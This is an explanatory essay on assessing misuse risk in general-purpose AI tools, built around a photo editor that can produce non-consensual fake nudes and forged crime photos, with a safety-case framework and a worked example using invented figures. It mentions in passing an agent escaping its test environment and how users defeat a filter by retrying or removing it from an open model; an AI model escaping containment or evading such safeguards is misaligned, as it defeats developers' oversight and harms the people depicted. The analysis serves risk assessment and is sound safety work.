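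The code separates three sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as redrawing a body realistically in a photo editor. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as making women's clothes more revealing when nobody asked. Affordances, such as an edit button beside every stranger's photograph, come largely from how people deploy the model, including which tools it can use and how closely somebody oversees it.

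Distinguishing between capability, propensity and affordance helps a developer choose a remedy. The developer might change the training data to limit the capability, train the model further to correct the propensity, or remove the button that provides the affordance. A core affordance can involve all three sources of risk.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) encourages methods that address specific risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", which is the aim of the separability test. But its safety chapter doesn't cover most photo editors. The chapter's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under it. Other providers must still comply with Article 5(1a), the EU's ban on fake nudes.

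Capability tests also miss some of what the code covers. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, proposes using these tests alongside safety benchmarks to decide which models need closer assessment.

In January 2025, the US agency NIST issued a second public draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk. Under the draft, developers of powerful general-purpose models should anticipate misuse before they build a model, measure the risk, and confirm that they can manage it before release. The appendices cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse, so the draft is less useful for common harms such as fake nudes.

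### The structure of a misuse safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest argument for an AI model is that the model can't do the dangerous task. A developer can't use that argument for a core affordance and has to show instead that its safeguards are good enough.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such an argument for an AI assistant that its developer hosts. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a chosen amount of risk. Three claims support it:

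1. The assistant could add this kind of risk only by helping novices along one specified route to harm.
2. The safeguards keep the added risk below the limit, and the developer will notice and correct any rise in time. The example allows one month.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

For the second claim, hired testers try to get the assistant to answer a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how long the testers take and adds time for obstacles such as account bans. It then estimates how many novices would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how often they would succeed, first without the assistant and then with the protected version. The difference between the two estimates is the assistant's marginal risk. The developer keeps testing after release and restricts access if the estimated risk approaches the limit.

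The first claim is probably the hardest to support, because the developer has to show that it has not overlooked another route. An analysis that covers only novices would miss a skilled attacker, a dishonest employee or an agent that escapes its test environment. Mylius suggests using STPA's causal scenarios to check for overlooked routes.

The numerical part of the example suits rare, serious harms. It defines a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of effort by a novice with less than $30,000. This fits fake nudes less well, because someone making one may give up after ten minutes and the total harm depends on how many people try. The developer of a photo editor could keep the same three claims but use daily counts of harmful images as evidence. The example does not cover open models.

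### A procedure for one capability

The following procedure combines the safety engineers' order of work with the four tests. No standard prescribes it in this form.

1. Name the capability without its purpose. "Redraws any part of a photograph realistically on request" is better than "retouches portraits", which leaves out the harm, or "undresses people", which leaves out everything else. The assessor should settle this description, based on the valued uses, before examining the harmful ones.
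2. List the uses by the steps they share, and mark where they separate. A shop removing a jacket from its model and a student undressing a classmate both upload a photograph, select the clothing and ask for a replacement. They differ in what the editor draws underneath and in whether the person agreed.
3. Apply the purpose, use-share, ease and separability tests to each harmful use, stating which product and which total the answers refer to.
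4. Estimate how often the harm would happen and how severe it would be. Keep the two estimates separate, and record the marginal risk as well.
5. Choose a control that acts where the harmful and valued uses separate, then use STPA to examine how that control could fail.
6. Write down what evidence would change the label, before collecting it.

The last step matters because people with a stake in the outcome could move the threshold after seeing the results. A company with a popular product has a reason to keep calling a harm an edge case, and a campaigner may have a reason to call it a core affordance.

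### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company runs a general photo editor on its own servers. The figures in this example are invented. Users request 1,000,000 edits a day, and 2% of these requests are attempts to undress a real person without consent. A filter blocks 90% of these attempts, and 80% of the rest produce a realistic image.

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 1,600 harmful images a day

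The company's product would generate about 584,000 fake nudes a year. The company could still accurately say that 98% of the product's use is harmless, that its filter stops nine attempts in ten, and that only 0.16% of requests produce a fake nude.

The result is very sensitive to the share of attempts the filter blocks. If it blocked 80% instead of 90%, the number of harmful images would double to 3,200 a day. To get below 100 a day, it would have to block more than 99.3%. Users can also retry. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of getting past the filter and producing the image, someone who tries ten times has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The company should therefore measure how many users eventually succeed as well as how many requests it blocks.

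Suppose there is also a rarer use. Ten times a day, someone tries to forge a photograph of a real person committing a crime, in order to provoke an attack on them. The filter looks for nudity, so it blocks none of these attempts.

| | Fake nude | Forged crime |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a day | 20,000 | 10 |
| Share of all edits | 2% | 0.001% |
| Share blocked | 90% | 0% |
| Success if not blocked | 80% | 80% |
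| Harmful images a day | 1,600 | 8 |

If one forged crime photograph in 1,000 led to a death, the editor would contribute to about three deaths a year. The scheme that Khlaaf and colleagues used for Codex puts a catastrophic hazard that happens occasionally (1C) in the same unacceptable band as a major hazard that happens frequently (3A). Both uses therefore need attention, although attempts to make fake nudes are 2,000 times as common. The assessor does not have to decide how many fake nudes are as bad as one death.

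The purpose test gives the same result for both, since the company did not build or advertise the editor for either. Both also pass the ease test because they need only a plain request. They differ on separability. The company can filter out most requests for nudity in a hosted editor and still let users retouch portraits, so undressing is a foreseeable misuse of this product. If the company released the underlying model for download, users could remove the filter, and undressing would probably be a core affordance of the model.

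Forged crime photographs are much harder to separate from legitimate edits. Film-makers, satirists and advertisers also put real people into invented scenes, and the image may look the same whatever the user plans to do with it. Forgery is therefore a core affordance of the editor, even though it accounts for one edit in 100,000. It is an edge case in frequency, but that is a poor reason to postpone dealing with it.

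The two uses need different controls. For fake nudes, the company can check both the request and the finished image, and send examples from complaints to the engineers who maintain the filter. For forged images of crimes, the company could mark every image as edited, keep records that help investigators trace it, and give the people shown in it a fast way to report it. Social networks could slow the spread of a reported image. These measures would leave film-makers free to work, but they would not stop people from seeing a forgery before anyone reports it.

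The assessor then states what would change each label. If tests showed that any filter strong enough to stop 99% of undressing requests also rejected one in five ordinary portraits, the company would have to treat undressing as a core affordance of the hosted editor too. Forged crimes would no longer count as a core affordance if a filter stopped nearly all of them and rejected hardly any legitimate scenes. A free rival that made the same images just as easily would reduce the editor's marginal risk but would not change either label.

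### The argument that safety is not a model property

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how people will use it. A model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, and the dangerous part may be a link that somebody adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

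Much of the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. An assessor cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented, or from code whether the computer's owner permitted the attack. Carlucci and colleagues found weaknesses in companies' lines of authority that no test of a model would reveal. In the worked example, the same model gets one label when it is behind a filter and another when people can download it. An assessor who ran the procedure on a model without considering the product or its users would make the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

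The capability is still relevant under their argument. The ISO/IEC guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. So a capability can be a hazard even though safety depends on the setting. Changes to a model can also matter in every setting, which is most important for open models. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology lacked that knowledge no matter who used them, at least until somebody supplied it.

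Defences outside the model also need someone to run them. Email providers already scan for fraud, but nobody checks every private message in which a student might send a fake nude. When no outside defence exists, or it would take effect only after the victim has been hurt, the developer has a stronger reason to limit what the model or product will do.

### Whether the method condemns every general tool

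Calling a use a core affordance describes how the harm arises and doesn't mean that nobody should sell the product. This answers a critic who objects that the analysis would count against cameras, kitchen knives and programming languages because almost any useful capability has a serious harmful use. The ISO/IEC guide accepts that every product has hazards and some remaining risk. The assessor still has to weigh the harm and choose a control, and for a kitchen knife the right choice may be to do nothing.

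Under STPA's narrower definition, a hazard is something to prevent, so it can't be something the product must do to be useful. This excludes "the editor can redraw bodies", just as it excludes "aircraft in flight". An example that does fit the definition is "the editor delivers a nude image of someone who has not consented". If an analyst can't state a hazard without describing the product's ordinary work, the harm depends on what people do afterwards, and the control probably has to come from outside the product.

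A more practical form of the objection is that a determined analyst can always imagine another misuse, and a small company could spend months on a list that changes nothing. The handbook advises grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and Mylius recommends starting with the losses that matter most. Both reduce the work, but they also bring back some of the judgement that a systematic method was supposed to constrain.

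The procedure also does not determine how much harm is acceptable. The ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society", which offers little help when the people who enjoy a photo editor are not the people harmed by the fake nudes it produces. Two assessors could agree on every figure in the example and still disagree about whether the company may keep the editor running while 1,600 fake nudes a day get through.
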